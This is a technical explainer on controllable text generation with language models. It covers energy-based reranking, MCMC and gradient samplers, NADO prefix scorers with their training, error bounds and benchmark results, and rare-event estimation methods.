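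The selected text follows the combined distribution exactly only as n goes to infinity. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 candidates per prompt. They also restricted the base model to its ten most probable tokens at each step, so even infinitely many candidates would not have reproduced the distribution of the model they had trained.

The simplest way to get formal translations is to use a formality classifier's score as the reward. A developer could also train an energy function with formal human translations as the real data. This function would correct faults besides informality, but it would also learn any difference in subject matter between the human texts and the base model's output.

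### What the experiments of 2020 found

Deng and colleagues tested the method on 40-token continuations of 120-token prompts. Their base model had 203 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They compared the base model combined with the energy-based model against an ordinary language model about twice the base model's size. The table gives test perplexities for the 24-layer versions.

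| Model | Parameters (millions) | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 203 | 14.89 | 18.14 |
| Larger ordinary model | 408 | 13.92 | 18.24 |
| Base model + one-directional energy | 203 + 203 | 13.81–13.82 | 17.46–17.48 |
| Base model + bidirectional energy | 203 + 203 | 12.38–12.42 | not reported |
| Base model + RoBERTa-Large energy | 203 + 355 | 12.10–12.16 | 15.17–15.22 |

On news, the one-directional energy was hardly better than training a larger model, so most of the advantage came from reading in both directions. Scoring whole texts also mattered, since using a network of the same one-directional design to correct each token's probability left perplexity on news unchanged at 14.89.

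The table gives perplexities as ranges because they depend on Z, the average of exp(−E) over the base model's samples, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 samples. The logarithm of a sample average tends to fall below the true value of ln Z, which makes the estimated perplexity too low. A second estimator tends to make it too high, and the two estimates form the range. These directions of error are guaranteed only for large enough samples, and even a narrow range can be wrong if the sample is missing rare texts with very low energy. For the last token, the researchers could compute exact values by trying every word in the vocabulary, and the estimates agreed well with them.

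Human raters compared continuations of 333 news prompts. They preferred the 12-layer combination with RoBERTa-Large to the base model on 59% of prompts and to the larger ordinary model on 60%. They showed no clear preference between the two ordinary models, although the models' perplexities differed by almost two points. They preferred the human original to the best combined model's continuation on 55% of prompts. The comparison favored the energy model because it selected from 10,000 candidates, while each ordinary model produced a single sample.

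The journal version, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, adds a test with a separate detector trained on text from other generators. The detector classified 18% of the base model's texts as human, compared with 32% of the combined model's. The improvement was therefore not limited to the energy network's own scores.

The same paper examines how well such classifiers generalise. A one-directional classifier distinguished human from generated continuations with 92% accuracy on books and 88% on news, whereas the generator's own log-probabilities did little better than chance. A classifier trained on books reached only 64% on news, but training on three corpora together restored the accuracy on each. A bidirectional classifier trained on those corpora was then tested on web text from GPT-2, where both the generator and the type of text were new to it. On output from the largest GPT-2 model,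 it reached 79% with top-k sampling and 61% without.

The classifiers had mostly learned the patterns of generated text and much less about human text. They gave random strings of tokens lower energy than real sentences, and changing a few names could reverse a classification. The low energy of random strings is harmless in the residual model because the base model almost never produces them. But it means the energy is useful only together with p, and probably only with the base model that supplied its training examples. Deng and colleagues also warn that a weak base model makes the search too inefficient to be practical.

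### Later uses of the same form

Researchers have since applied energies to other tasks. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) cites a 2021 system that reranks machine translations, as well as a diffusion language model and a reward model from 2025. *Entriever* (2025) uses an energy to judge whether several pieces of retrieved knowledge, taken together, fit a dialogue, and compares residual and non-residual versions.

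The draw-and-select procedure is now routine, but it usually uses a reward model trained on human preferences or an automatic answer checker. Replacing the energy in this way makes sense for assistants, because developers train them to write differently from the average web page, and an energy that favours typical human text would partly undo that training.

### Revising a draft instead of choosing one

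If the base model hardly ever produces an acceptable text, a decoder can start from a draft and change it repeatedly until the draft's energy is low. Methods that do this are forms of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution by making many small random changes. Like resampling, they do not need Z.

Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, add up energies from several existing models. BERT scores fluency, a classifier scores the attribute, and two further terms penalise departures from a source sentence. At each step the sampler masks one random word and lets BERT propose a replacement. It accepts the new text with probability

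min(1, exp(E_old − E_new) × b(old word)/b(new word))

where b is BERT's probability for a word in that position. The second factor corrects for BERT proposing some words more often than others. With equal b, the sampler always accepts a replacement that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises it by 1 with probability 0.37.

The procedure visits every position 8 to 15 times, so a 20-word sentence needs 160 to 300 proposals. Computing the fluency energy just once requires masking each of the 20 words in turn. Changing one word at a time also makes it hard to move away from a poor draft. Turning "he was" into "they were" means passing through "they was" or "he were". If the intermediate version has an energy 7 units higher, the sampler accepts it about once in 1,100 attempts. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) saw this effect in *COLD Decoding* when they used Mix and Match to adapt story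 endings to a changed premise. The endings stayed close to the originals and often did not fit the new story.

*A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah et al., 2023) avoids the problem by using a large language model to propose a rewrite of the whole text at each step. The rewrites can change the text's length, and this method sampled more accurately than editing one word at a time.

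Gradients can also be used to find changes that lower the energy. For images, a program can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the energy, then adjust all the pixels at once. Words can't be changed slightly, so Qin and colleagues replace each token with a vector of adjustable logits, one for every word in the vocabulary. Their method, COLD, repeatedly moves these vectors in the direction that lowers the energy and adds random noise, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. After about 2,000 steps, it converts the vectors back into words, choosing mainly among those to which the base model gives high probability at each position.

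*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) presents MuCoLa, a method that shortens the vectors. Each position holds an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent a token, and every step moves it to the nearest real token's embedding. Without this rounding, most low-energy results were garbled. The developer sets a threshold, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. A penalty grows while the text misses the threshold and shrinks towards zero once the text meets it, leaving only the base model's log-probability. MuCoLa needs up to 250 steps and takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding.

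Both groups tested their methods on writing a sentence with a given set of words, against NeuroLogic, a search algorithm built for this task.

| Method | Coverage | Perplexity | Human fluency rating (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 28.6 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 55.0 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 99.7% | 23.5 | 2.29 |

The coverage column needs some caution because Qin and colleagues define coverage as the average share of required words present, while Kumar and colleagues reprint the same figures as the share of sentences containing all of them. Under either definition, the revision methods included more of the required words, but people found their sentences less fluent. MuCoLa had low perplexity but did not receive the best human rating.

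MuCoLa also has to fix the text's length in advance, and at 50 tokens many of its texts ended in repetition. Its attribute classifier has to share the base model's embeddings, which rules out most ready-made classifiers. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) proves that earlier gradient-based text samplers converge to a different distribution from the intended one. Its corrected samplers gave better control and more fluent text.

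Recent work has moved back towards ordinary left-to-right generation. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) alternates between using gradients to pick a favourable token for each position and generating a new draft from the base model with its logits biased towards those tokens.

Lin and Zhang intervene only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. There, the decoder uses the reward model's gradient to choose one token to insert, lets the base model continue, and keeps the best of a few continuations. (The selection formula as printed favours tokens that lower the reward, presumably a sign error.) On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64 and 44.1% without steering. When they removed the gradient but kept the segment-by-segment selection, accuracy was still 52.9%. The gradient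 mattered more against prompts that supply the beginning of a harmful answer, where it cut the share of successful attacks from 38% to 26%.

### When a sequence scorer is enough

In most cases, the success probability R determines whether to score finished texts or train a prefix scorer. If a translator already produces formal sentences 20% of the time, best-of-14 gives 96% compliance with an accurate classifier, and the draws can run in parallel, so training a prefix scorer would be hard to justify. At R = 0.001, the same approach would take about a thousand times as much compute for every request.

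The longer a text is, the less likely it is to have the desired attribute throughout. Suppose each sentence is formal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A ten-sentence text is then formal throughout 11% of the time, so getting one takes about nine draws of the whole text on average. A thirty-sentence text takes about 800. Selecting sentence by sentence takes only 1.25 draws per sentence on average, but it requires a scorer that can judge an unfinished text. This method also works less well for attributes that depend on planning ahead, such as rhyme or a required ending.

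Some applications need token-level guidance even when R is high. A chat service that displays words as the model generates them can't first generate several complete answers and choose among them. But a developer who can't see the logits has to select among finished texts, even if that is inefficient.

The two approaches can also be combined, using a prefix scorer to raise the acceptance rate and the oracle to discard the remaining failures. Kim and colleagues show that if the oracle accepts a share A of the guided texts, filtering reduces the divergence of q* from the output by exactly −ln A. At A = 0.5, filtering takes an average of two draws per accepted text and removes 0.69 nats of divergence. It does not correct any distortion that the prefix scorer introduced among the accepted texts.

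## Training a prefix scorer on the base model's own samples

When selecting among finished texts takes too much computation, the decoder needs an estimate of the success probability R for every prefix. NADO trains a neural network R_θ, with weights θ, to estimate R. The base model generates the training texts, so a developer needs the frozen model, an oracle and a supply of typical inputs, but no human-labelled examples.

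### Giving every prefix the final label

As Meng and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as Spanish sentences or sets of required words, and sample several texts from the base model for each one.
2. Run the oracle on each finished text to get a label C of 1 or 0.
3. Give the same label to every prefix of that text, from the empty prefix to the whole text.
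4. Train R_θ to predict the label from the input and the prefix.

A text of 20 tokens thus yields 21 training examples. The loss for a prefix h is the cross-entropy

−C ln R_θ(h) − (1 − C) ln(1 − R_θ(h))

which is small when the network gave a high probability to the label that occurred.

A single label says little about a prefix. In the two-token example, texts that start with "Hey" succeed only 10% of the time, but each success gives the prefix "Hey" a label of 1. The labels are right on average because the base model wrote the continuations. Of 1,000 samples, about 800 start with "Hey", and the oracle accepts about 80 of those. The average loss over the 800 is

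−0.1 ln R_θ − 0.9 ln(1 − R_θ)

If R(h) is 0.1, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.325, when R_θ(h) is also 0.1. It rises to 0.362 when R_θ(h) is 0.2. The loss is lowest at R(h) for any prefix h, because the average label is R(h) by definition and the loss is linear in the label. *DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the paper on NADO's successor, therefore calls the label an unbiased estimate. Squared error would work too, because it is also lowest at the average label. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes fitting a scorer to the results of sampled continuations as a popular approach.

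The labels are right on average but noisy. If 32 sampled texts begin with a prefix whose R is 0.1, the fraction that succeed has a standard error of about 0.05, half the true value. A long prefix usually occurs in only one sample. The method therefore depends on the network generalising across similar prefixes and inputs.

The procedure can be applied to attributes other than keywords and formality. *BOOST* (2023) uses it with an oracle for common sense, training only the added network.

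### Why the samples should come from the base model

R depends on how the base model continues a prefix, so a scorer trained on continuations from another source can be wrong even if it learns them perfectly. Suppose that 30% of human letters starting with "Hey" are formal, compared with 60% of those starting with "Good". A classifier trained on these letters would make the decoder start with "Hey" 67% of the time. The correct share is 40%, because the base model is less likely than people to produce a formal letter after starting with "Hey".

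Meng and colleagues make this objection to FUDGE's prefix classifier. It applies to the formality experiment, for which Yang and Klein trained the classifier on GYAFC, a collection of formal and informal sentences. For their poetry and topic experiments, they trained the classifiers on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium, the model they were steering, so the objection does not apply there.

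Sampling from the base model does not remove every mismatch. In the translation experiment, NADO's oracle is a classifier trained on GYAFC. It no longer scores unfinished sentences, but it still scores machine translations of conversations, which differ from the text it was trained on.

A further problem is that the base model's samples rarely contain the prefixes that matter most after steering. For example, an opening might appear in one of every 1,000 base-model texts and lead to success 90% of the time, while all other openings succeed 1% of the time. Under the target distribution q*, 8% of texts start with this opening. The decoder would then rely on the scorer's estimate for it about 80 times as often as it occurs in the training data.

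In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) blame this gap for the weakness of earlier methods. They train a scorer on the base model's samples, use it to guide the model, and train it again on the guided texts. The second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1 on a dialogue task, but only from 4.25 to 4.3 on summarisation. Retraining also changes what the scorer estimates, because the continuations now come from the steered model. That suits their aim of a high reward. To keep estimating R, a developer can take prefixes from anywhere but has to continue them with the base model or use weights to correct for the difference.

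The same paper provides evidence that the scorer's training samples do not always have to come from the model being steered. A scorer trained on samples from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the reward by 11.8 points for that model, by 11.5 for a related 1-billion-parameter model and by 12.8 for a related 8-billion-parameter model. However, the three models probably write similar texts, and the decoder used the scores only to rank candidates, which is less demanding than estimating probabilities.

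The samples should also come from inputs like those the finished system will receive. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a related method, controlled decoding, did not improve Llama3-8B-Instruct on a dialogue dataset. Changing the learning rate and network design did not help, although one of the designs had worked when Qwen-3-8B generated the responses. The paper suggests that the model's responses to the training prompts may have differed too much from its responses to the test prompts. Base-model samples are still the sensible default, since they give the right answer with enough data.

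### The consistency penalty

Cross-entropy treats each prefix separately. It does not require neighbouring estimates to satisfy forward consistency. Meng and colleagues therefore add a penalty. For a prefix h, let

m = Σᵥ p(v | h) R_θ(hv)

be the average estimate one token later. The penalty is the KL divergence between two yes/no distributions, one with success probability m and the other with success probability R_θ(h):

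m ln( m / R_θ(h) ) + (1 − m) ln( (1 − m) / (1 − R_θ(h)) )

The penalty is 0 when m equals the network's estimate for the prefix. If the network estimates 0.1 after "Hey" and 0.6 after "Good", then m is 0.2, and an estimate of 0.3 for the empty prefix gives a penalty of 0.026. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty. Meng and colleagues set λ to 1.0 for required words and to 0.1 for translation, where they chose among five values from 0.01 to 1.0.

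The penalty needs no labels because it compares the network's outputs with each other, using the base model's exact next-token probabilities. It also involves tokens that do not occur in the sample. If a sampled text continues with "Good", the cross-entropy trains only the estimate for "Good", while m also includes the estimates for "Hey" and every other token in the vocabulary.

On the required-words task, Meng and colleagues trained NADO with and without the penalty for up to ten epochs (passes through the training data). Without the penalty, coverage held steady, but BLEU became less stable as training continued and the network overfitted. This fits the theory, in which an inconsistent scorer can still favour accepted texts over rejected ones but distorts the probabilities among the accepted texts, on which the base model's fluency depends. Lu and colleagues later tracked the penalty during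 NADO's training and found that it first rose and then fell slowly, so the network spends part of its training far from consistency.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

A decoder needs R_θ(hv) for every candidate token v. NADO's network processes the prefix h once and outputs an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. Running the network separately on each extended prefix would take about 50,000 runs per step for GPT-2. The decoder multiplies each token's estimate by its probability under the base model, then rescales the results. The same estimates make the sum in the consistency penalty quick to compute.

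A network that scores each possible next token v from the prefix h alone loses some accuracy, because it has to predict the token's effect without reading hv, the prefix with that token added. A network that reads hv can process the prefix and token together more thoroughly, but the extra computation limits how many candidates it can check.

Meng and colleagues used small auxiliary networks. For translation, theirs shares the encoder that the base model, MarianMT, uses to read the Spanish sentence, and adds a 3-layer decoder. By their count, MarianMT's own decoder has 12 layers. For generating text that must include certain words, they ran a transformer with 4 layers, 12 attention heads and 768-dimensional internal representations alongside GPT-2 Large. Because the two models can run in parallel and the added one is smaller, they estimate that each step needs at most twice the computing resources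 of the base model alone. Each task needed only one graphics card, a consumer RTX 2080 Ti for translation and an A6000 for required words.

The auxiliary model's output layer starts with all its weights at zero, so every token gets the same score and the combined model is identical to the base model when training begins. Random initial weights would make some tokens more likely for no reason, and training would have to undo that.

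### Getting varied samples

MarianMT puts so much probability on one translation that its eight samples for a sentence were usually identical. Identical translations get identical labels, so they can show which Spanish sentences lead to formal English, but not which English words make a translation formal. The network has to learn that by comparing translations of different sentences.

Meng and colleagues therefore sample at a higher temperature T, which evens out the probabilities. They draw each text y with probability proportional to p(y)^(1/T) and multiply its loss by p(y)^(1−1/T). The two exponents add up to 1, so each text again counts in proportion to p(y). For the first token of the toy example, T = 5/4 changes the probabilities from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.75 and 0.25. Weights proportional to 1.06 and 0.81 then restore the original proportions.

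The weights vary more for whole texts. If one translation has a log-probability of −10 and another −20, the first counts about 7 times as much at T = 5/4 and about 55 times as much at T = 5/3. A high temperature therefore produces varied samples but lets a few of them dominate the loss. In practice, ordinary decoders apply the temperature to each token separately, which does not give exactly p(y)^(1/T) for the whole text. The exact weight is p(y) divided by the probability with which the decoder drew y, and the decoder already computes both numbers.

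For required words, Meng and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.8 and describe no such correction. The network then estimates the success probability of a truncated base model. That is reasonable if the final decoder truncates in the same way, but truncation can exclude good options. In the toy example, "Hey" alone reaches the threshold of 0.8, so no training text would start with "Good", the better opening. Weighting cannot fix this, because it only scales the loss on texts that were sampled.

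### How errors in R affect the text

Meng and colleagues prove two bounds on the damage from a wrong estimate. Suppose R_θ is within a factor δ of R for every prefix, and let q be the distribution that the decoder produces with R_θ. For texts of L tokens,

KL(q*‖q) < (2L + 2) ln δ

and if R_θ also satisfies forward consistency,

KL(q*‖q) < 2 ln δ

The proof compares the two probabilities of an accepted text y. The intermediate estimates cancel, as they do for the exact R, but an inconsistent scorer leaves behind the factor Zᵢ by which the decoder has to rescale at each step i:

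q*(y)/q(y) = [R_θ(start)/R(start)] × [1/R_θ(y)] × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_L

Each of the first two terms is at most δ, and each Zᵢ is at most δ². Taking logarithms gives the first bound. Under forward consistency, every Zᵢ is 1, so the bound does not depend on the length of the text.

The first bound can be very loose. In the toy example, if the scorer's estimate for *a* is 0.2, double the correct 0.1, and its other estimates are right, the first token's weights become 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for *a* and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for *b*. The decoder then chooses *a* first 57% of the time instead of 40%. The actual divergence is 0.4 ln(0.40/0.57) + 0.6 ln(0.60/0.43), or about 0.06 nats. With L = 2 and δ = 2, the bound is 6 ln 2, or about 4.2 nats.

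Forward consistency would have ruled out this error. Finished texts that start with the prefix *a* have an average score of 0.1, so a consistent scorer could not score *a* at 0.2. By the same reasoning, a consistent scorer that is right about all finished texts is right about every prefix. Its errors can come only from misjudging finished texts, and each misjudged text counts once, regardless of its length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a similar result for graded rewards.

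They also show that divergence does grow with length when the scorer is not consistent. In their example, the base model chooses among three letters at random and the oracle accepts any string without a *c*. The scorer is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a small percentage. If it overrates them by 10%, the decoder picks *a* 52.4% of the time at each step instead of 50%. This adds 0.0011 nats of divergence per token, or 0.11 nats over 100 tokens and 1.1 over 1,000. The corresponding bounds, 19 and 191 nats, also grow with length but are far too pessimistic. When a trained network replaced the invented error, the divergence of ordinary token-by-token steering again grew with length relative to that of a decoder that can delete tokens and try again.

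Moderate errors in R are tolerable for short outputs, but long documents need a more consistent scorer. Training with a penalty encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it, and neither part of the loss matches the bounds well. Steering depends on the ratio between estimates, so doubling an estimate does the same harm whether R is 0.1 or 0.001. But doubling it raises the cross-entropy by 0.037 nats at R = 0.1 and by only 0.0003 at R = 0.001, so the training signal for this error is more than 100 times weaker when success is rare.

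### Why some texts still fail

Strictly speaking, the bounds never apply to a yes/no oracle that rejects anything, because a rejected text has R = 0 and NADO's estimates, which are always positive, can't be within any factor of 0. Fine-tuning doesn't avoid this problem either, because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the fine-tuned model can still write every text the original model could.

The risk of failure accumulates with each step. If the scorer leaves a 0.1% chance of an irreparable mistake at each of 30 steps, about 3% of texts fail.

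When certain words are required, the step that can't be repaired is usually the last one, when the model ends the text before a required word has appeared. A developer can prevent this by scoring finished texts with the oracle instead of the network, as Rohatgi and colleagues do in several experiments. The end marker then gets a score of exactly 0 while a word is missing. Used alone, this rule would distort the text, as described earlier, but a good scorer will already have steered the text toward the missing word. The text can still reach a length limit before the word appears, and the decoder then has to discard it and start again.

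### Results with required words

Meng and colleagues ran their main test on CommonGen, where a model has to write a plausible sentence containing a given set of everyday words, in any order or grammatical form. The dataset has 32,651 word sets for training and 993 for development. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the task, then froze it and sampled 32 texts for each word set, or about a million texts if they used every training word set. They also tested Yelp reviews, which had to include seven given words, and news sentences, which had to include four. In both, the words had to appear in a fixed order and in exactly the form given.

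| Task and base model | BLEU-4, base | BLEU-4, NADO | Coverage, base | Coverage, NADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, GPT-2 Large | 23.5 | 30.8 | 87.0% | 97.1% |
| CommonGen, GPT-2 Base | 23.0 | 24.0 | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| Yelp, GPT-2 Large | 4.8 | 6.0 | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| News, GPT-2 Large | 3.4 | 4.5 | 74.0% | 91.9% |

Coverage rose in every case. To check whether the extra parameters caused the gain, the researchers trained the same added network simply to make accepted texts more likely. On CommonGen with GPT-2 Large, this reached a BLEU of only 24.8 and a coverage of 90.2%.

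GPT-2 Base, the smallest model in the family, gained almost as much coverage as GPT-2 Large but only one BLEU point. This is expected given the target distribution, because steering can select the base model's acceptable sentences but cannot improve them. In one of the paper's examples, the base model was given "create", "pottery" and "wheel" and left out "create". NADO included all three words, but its output, "create a pottery wheel in the garden", describes a scene poorly.

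Human raters also found that NADO improved the large model's output. Two crowd workers scored each sentence from 1 to 3, and the average overall rating rose from 2.37 for the base model to 2.47 with NADO, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.02). Reference sentences written by people got 2.56, so NADO closed about half the gap. The references scored only 2.59 for including the required words meaningfully, which suggests that the practical maximum on this scale is well below 3.

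The gain in BLEU depends heavily on the baseline. Lu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, reran the comparison and got a BLEU of 27.6 and coverage of 87.4% from fine-tuned GPT-2 Large without steering. NADO raised BLEU to 30.3 with the original type of auxiliary network and to 30.8 with GPT-2 Base as the auxiliary network. Coverage improved as much as before, but the BLEU gain shrank from 7.3 points to about 3.

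They also varied the number of samples per word set, using GPT-2 Base as the added network:

| Samples per word set | BLEU-4 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.6 | 87.4% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 85.1% |
| 4 | 25.1 | 87.4% |
| 8 | 27.4 | 91.3% |
| 16 | 29.1 | 93.8% |
| 32 | 30.8 | 97.6% |
| 64 | 30.8 | 97.8% |

With four training samples per word set, the steered model had lower BLEU than the unsteered model and no better coverage. It did better on both measures only with 16 or more samples, and going beyond 32 added almost nothing. Developers whose oracle is expensive, such as a large language model acting as judge, should account for the cost of labelling this many samples before choosing NADO.

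Later papers quote NADO's results in ways that seem to conflict. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists NADO's BLEU of 30.8 next to a constraint satisfaction of 88.8%, far below the original 97.1%. The 2025 paper probably uses a stricter measure. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) distinguishes coverage from the success rate, the share of sentences that contain all the required words. If a system includes each required word 97.1% of the time and misses words independently, it includes all four words in a set 88.9% of the time. On this reading, about one in nine of NADO's sentences still failed, whereas the 2025 paper reports 100% constraint satisfaction for guidance by hidden Markov models.

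GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer models need less steering for this task. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Flan-T5 Large, a model trained to follow instructions, reached a coverage of 95.8% and a BLEU of 34.5 without steering, a higher BLEU than GPT-2 Large reached with NADO. Steering might still raise the coverage of such a model, but the large gains of 2022 came from a base model that often left out the words it was given.

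### Results with formal translation

For the second task, Meng and colleagues translated transcribed Spanish conversations, which are full of hesitations and repetitions, into formal English. They took 10,000 Spanish sentences, 7% of the training set, and sampled eight translations of each from MarianMT, a 2018 model. This gave 80,000 labelled texts, compared with about 105,000 for FUDGE's classifier. All systems used greedy decoding. BLEU measures how closely the output matches fluent, rewritten translations that no system was trained on. The formality score is the average probability a classifier assigns to the output being formal.

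| System | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO, T = 1 | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, T = 5/4 | 21.04 | 0.53 |
| NADO, T = 5/3 | 20.77 | 0.52 |

NADO's lead over FUDGE is about 3 BLEU points but only 0.01 to 0.03 in formality. The paper reports no error bars, on the grounds that repeating generation would take too many resources. Without error bars, the 0.2 BLEU difference between T = 1 and T = 5/4 is too small to show that a higher temperature helps. The lead over MarianMT is better supported, since Lu and colleagues found a similar gain with GPT-2 Large as the translator, where NADO raised BLEU from 16.8 to 20.8 and formality from 0.44 to 0.53.

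Meng and colleagues attribute NADO's lead over FUDGE to training on the base model's own samples. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two systems also differ in other ways. NADO's network takes the Spanish source as input and was trained on sentences from the same conversations. FUDGE's classifier is a smaller, older kind of network that takes only the English prefix as input and was trained on unrelated text. Meng and colleagues did not run a fair test, which would train the same network once on base-model samples and once on outside data.

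Training on the conversations clearly helps a lot on this task. When Yang and Klein fine-tuned MarianMT on the dataset's original, informal translations, it reached a BLEU of 22.03 without any steering, which is higher than NADO's. But its formality fell to 0.41, and the fine-tuning required translated sentences, while NADO used only the Spanish side.

Part of the improvement is also superficial. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle may react to fillers such as "hmm" and "uh" and to contractions such as "gonna", and that NADO tends to remove them. In one of their examples, NADO only capitalises the first letter of "where there's trouble". Yang and Klein likewise noticed that FUDGE often just corrected punctuation or capitalisation. Such edits make a transcript more formal, and a developer may want them, but a few lines of code could make most of them.

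In another example, NADO makes a more serious error by omitting a sentence fragment. The Spanish speaker breaks off after "Y ya para muchos", which the unsteered model translates as "And already for many" and the formal reference as "And for many". The oracle cannot detect NADO's omission because it scores only the formality of the English, not whether it matches the Spanish.

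## Training when the attribute is rare or learning is unstable

NADO learns the success probability R from the base model's successes and failures, so it needs enough of both. If the oracle accepts one text in a thousand, a set of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing no accepted text. A network that predicts failure for every prefix is then right 99.9% of the time, but it gives every token the same score and so leaves the base model's output distribution unchanged.

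The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because it is low from the start. A constant estimate of 0.001 gives a loss of only 0.008 nats per prefix. Suppose half the prefixes have an R of 0.0019 and the other half 0.0001. Learning to tell them apart would make a large difference to the decoder but would lower the loss by only 0.0005 nats.

Drawing more samples helps slowly when the attribute is rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for a sufficiently rare event, the plain average over samples is almost certain to be zero. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), a reliable estimate of a probability around 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples. Those samples estimate R for one prompt before the first token, whereas a prefix scorer needs R for every prefix.

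### Warm-up and importance sampling

Meng and colleagues built a case of this kind on purpose. In their main experiments, GPT-2 Large received the required words as input. In the hard version they fine-tuned it on the same kind of sentences without showing it the words, so only the scorer knew which words to include. On CommonGen, the base model's sentences then contained 8.5% of the required words, by luck. Full success is much rarer than that. If four words each appeared independently 8.5% of the time, all four would appear in about one text in 19,000. (Related words tend to occur together, so the true rate is probably higher.)

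Their solution has four steps:

1. Collect texts that the oracle accepts, and train the scorer to make the steered model more likely to produce them. This is the warm-up. Only the scorer's weights change.
2. Generate new texts from the base model with the warmed-up scorer guiding it. Call the distribution of these texts q̂.
3. Label the new texts with the oracle.
4. Train the scorer with the usual NADO loss, but multiply each text's loss by p(y)/q̂(y).

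The last three steps are importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and uses weights to correct for its difference from the target distribution. Suppose R is 0.001 and the guided model succeeds half the time without otherwise distorting the probabilities. Each success then gets a weight of 0.002 and each failure a weight of about 2. Among 1,000 texts, the 500 successes have a total weight of 1, the same as the one success expected from sampling the base model. The network therefore still learns the base model's R, but from 500 examples of success instead of one. The developer doesn't have to update q̂ in every epoch.

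The table gives BLEU-4 and coverage. The last two rows show the ordinary version of the task, for comparison.

| System | CommonGen | Yelp | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that does not see the words | 3.9 / 8.5% | 0.4 / 5.4% | 0.8 / 0.9% |
| + warm-up | 20.9 / 79.7% | 4.3 / 75.4% | 2.8 / 66.7% |
| + warm-up and NADO training | 26.2 / 96.1% | 5.4 / 95.6% | 4.7 / 92.3% |
| Base model that sees the words + NADO training | 30.8 / 97.1% | 6.0 / 96.7% | 4.5 / 91.9% |
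| Base model that sees the words + warm-up and NADO training | 30.3 / 95.9% | 4.7 / 92.8% | 4.4 / 86.1% |

Warm-up accounts for most of the rise in coverage, but after it the outputs still omit a fifth of the required words on CommonGen. NADO training cuts that share to 4%. Final coverage is close to the ordinary version's, but BLEU is almost five points lower.

When the base model already sees the words, warm-up makes the results worse on all three datasets. This may be because warm-up teaches the steered model to imitate the example texts. If people wrote those texts, their distribution differs from that of the base model's own successful outputs, and NADO training would then have to undo part of what the scorer learned.

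Warm-up also needs accepted texts, which NADO otherwise doesn't. These are easy to make when the attribute is a set of required words, because words taken from any sentence can serve as its requirement, but for an unusual style they may not exist. Telling the base model what is wanted is usually a better first step. On CommonGen, giving the base model the required words raised its coverage from 8.5% to 87.0% before any steering. With a current instruction-following model, a prompt can serve the same purpose.

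### When the correction weights fail

A text's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. Over 50 tokens, the weight is about 117 if the base model gives each token 10% more probability than the guided model does, and 0.005 if it gives each token 10% less. A few texts can then dominate the loss. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) monitors this with the effective sample size, but warns that a high value doesn't prove the weights are sound. If the guided model has learned only one way to succeed, texts that succeed in other ways never appear in the sample, so their large weights go unnoticed.

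A simple safeguard is to draw half the texts from the unguided base model and half from the guided one. The correct weight is then 2p/(p + q̂), which can't exceed 2. However, most of the texts from the base model will lack the attribute.

### Other ways to find successes

When a text must contain a particular token, the oracle's yes/no label discards the probability the base model gave that token at each step. Suppose that probability is 1 in 10,000 at each of 20 steps. About one text in 500 contains the token and gets the label 1, and the rest get 0. Yang and colleagues instead add up the token's probability at every step until it appears, which gives about 0.002 for every text. The average is the same, but every text now contributes to it. With about a million samples, they estimated a probability of 4 in a billion with a relative standard error of 0.74%.

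They used these sums only as reference values for testing other methods. The same sums, started from any prefix, could replace the 0/1 labels in NADO training for exact tokens, but not directly for inflected forms. With several required words, a text contributes only after all but one have appeared. This approach doesn't help with formality.

The weighted ensemble method of Liu, Didier and colleagues works with any oracle and needs no training. It generates many texts in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them by how promising they look, based for instance on the language model's internal activations. It then copies texts in small promising groups and drops some from large unpromising ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. If 2 of 100 texts look promising, their group has a weight of 0.02. If the method then gives each group 50 texts, each promising text weighs 0.0004 and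 each other text 0.0196. If 10 promising texts and no others succeed, the estimate of R is 0.004.

Poor sorting makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Liu and colleagues developed the method to measure how often a model misbehaves, but a developer could also use the weighted texts to train a scorer.

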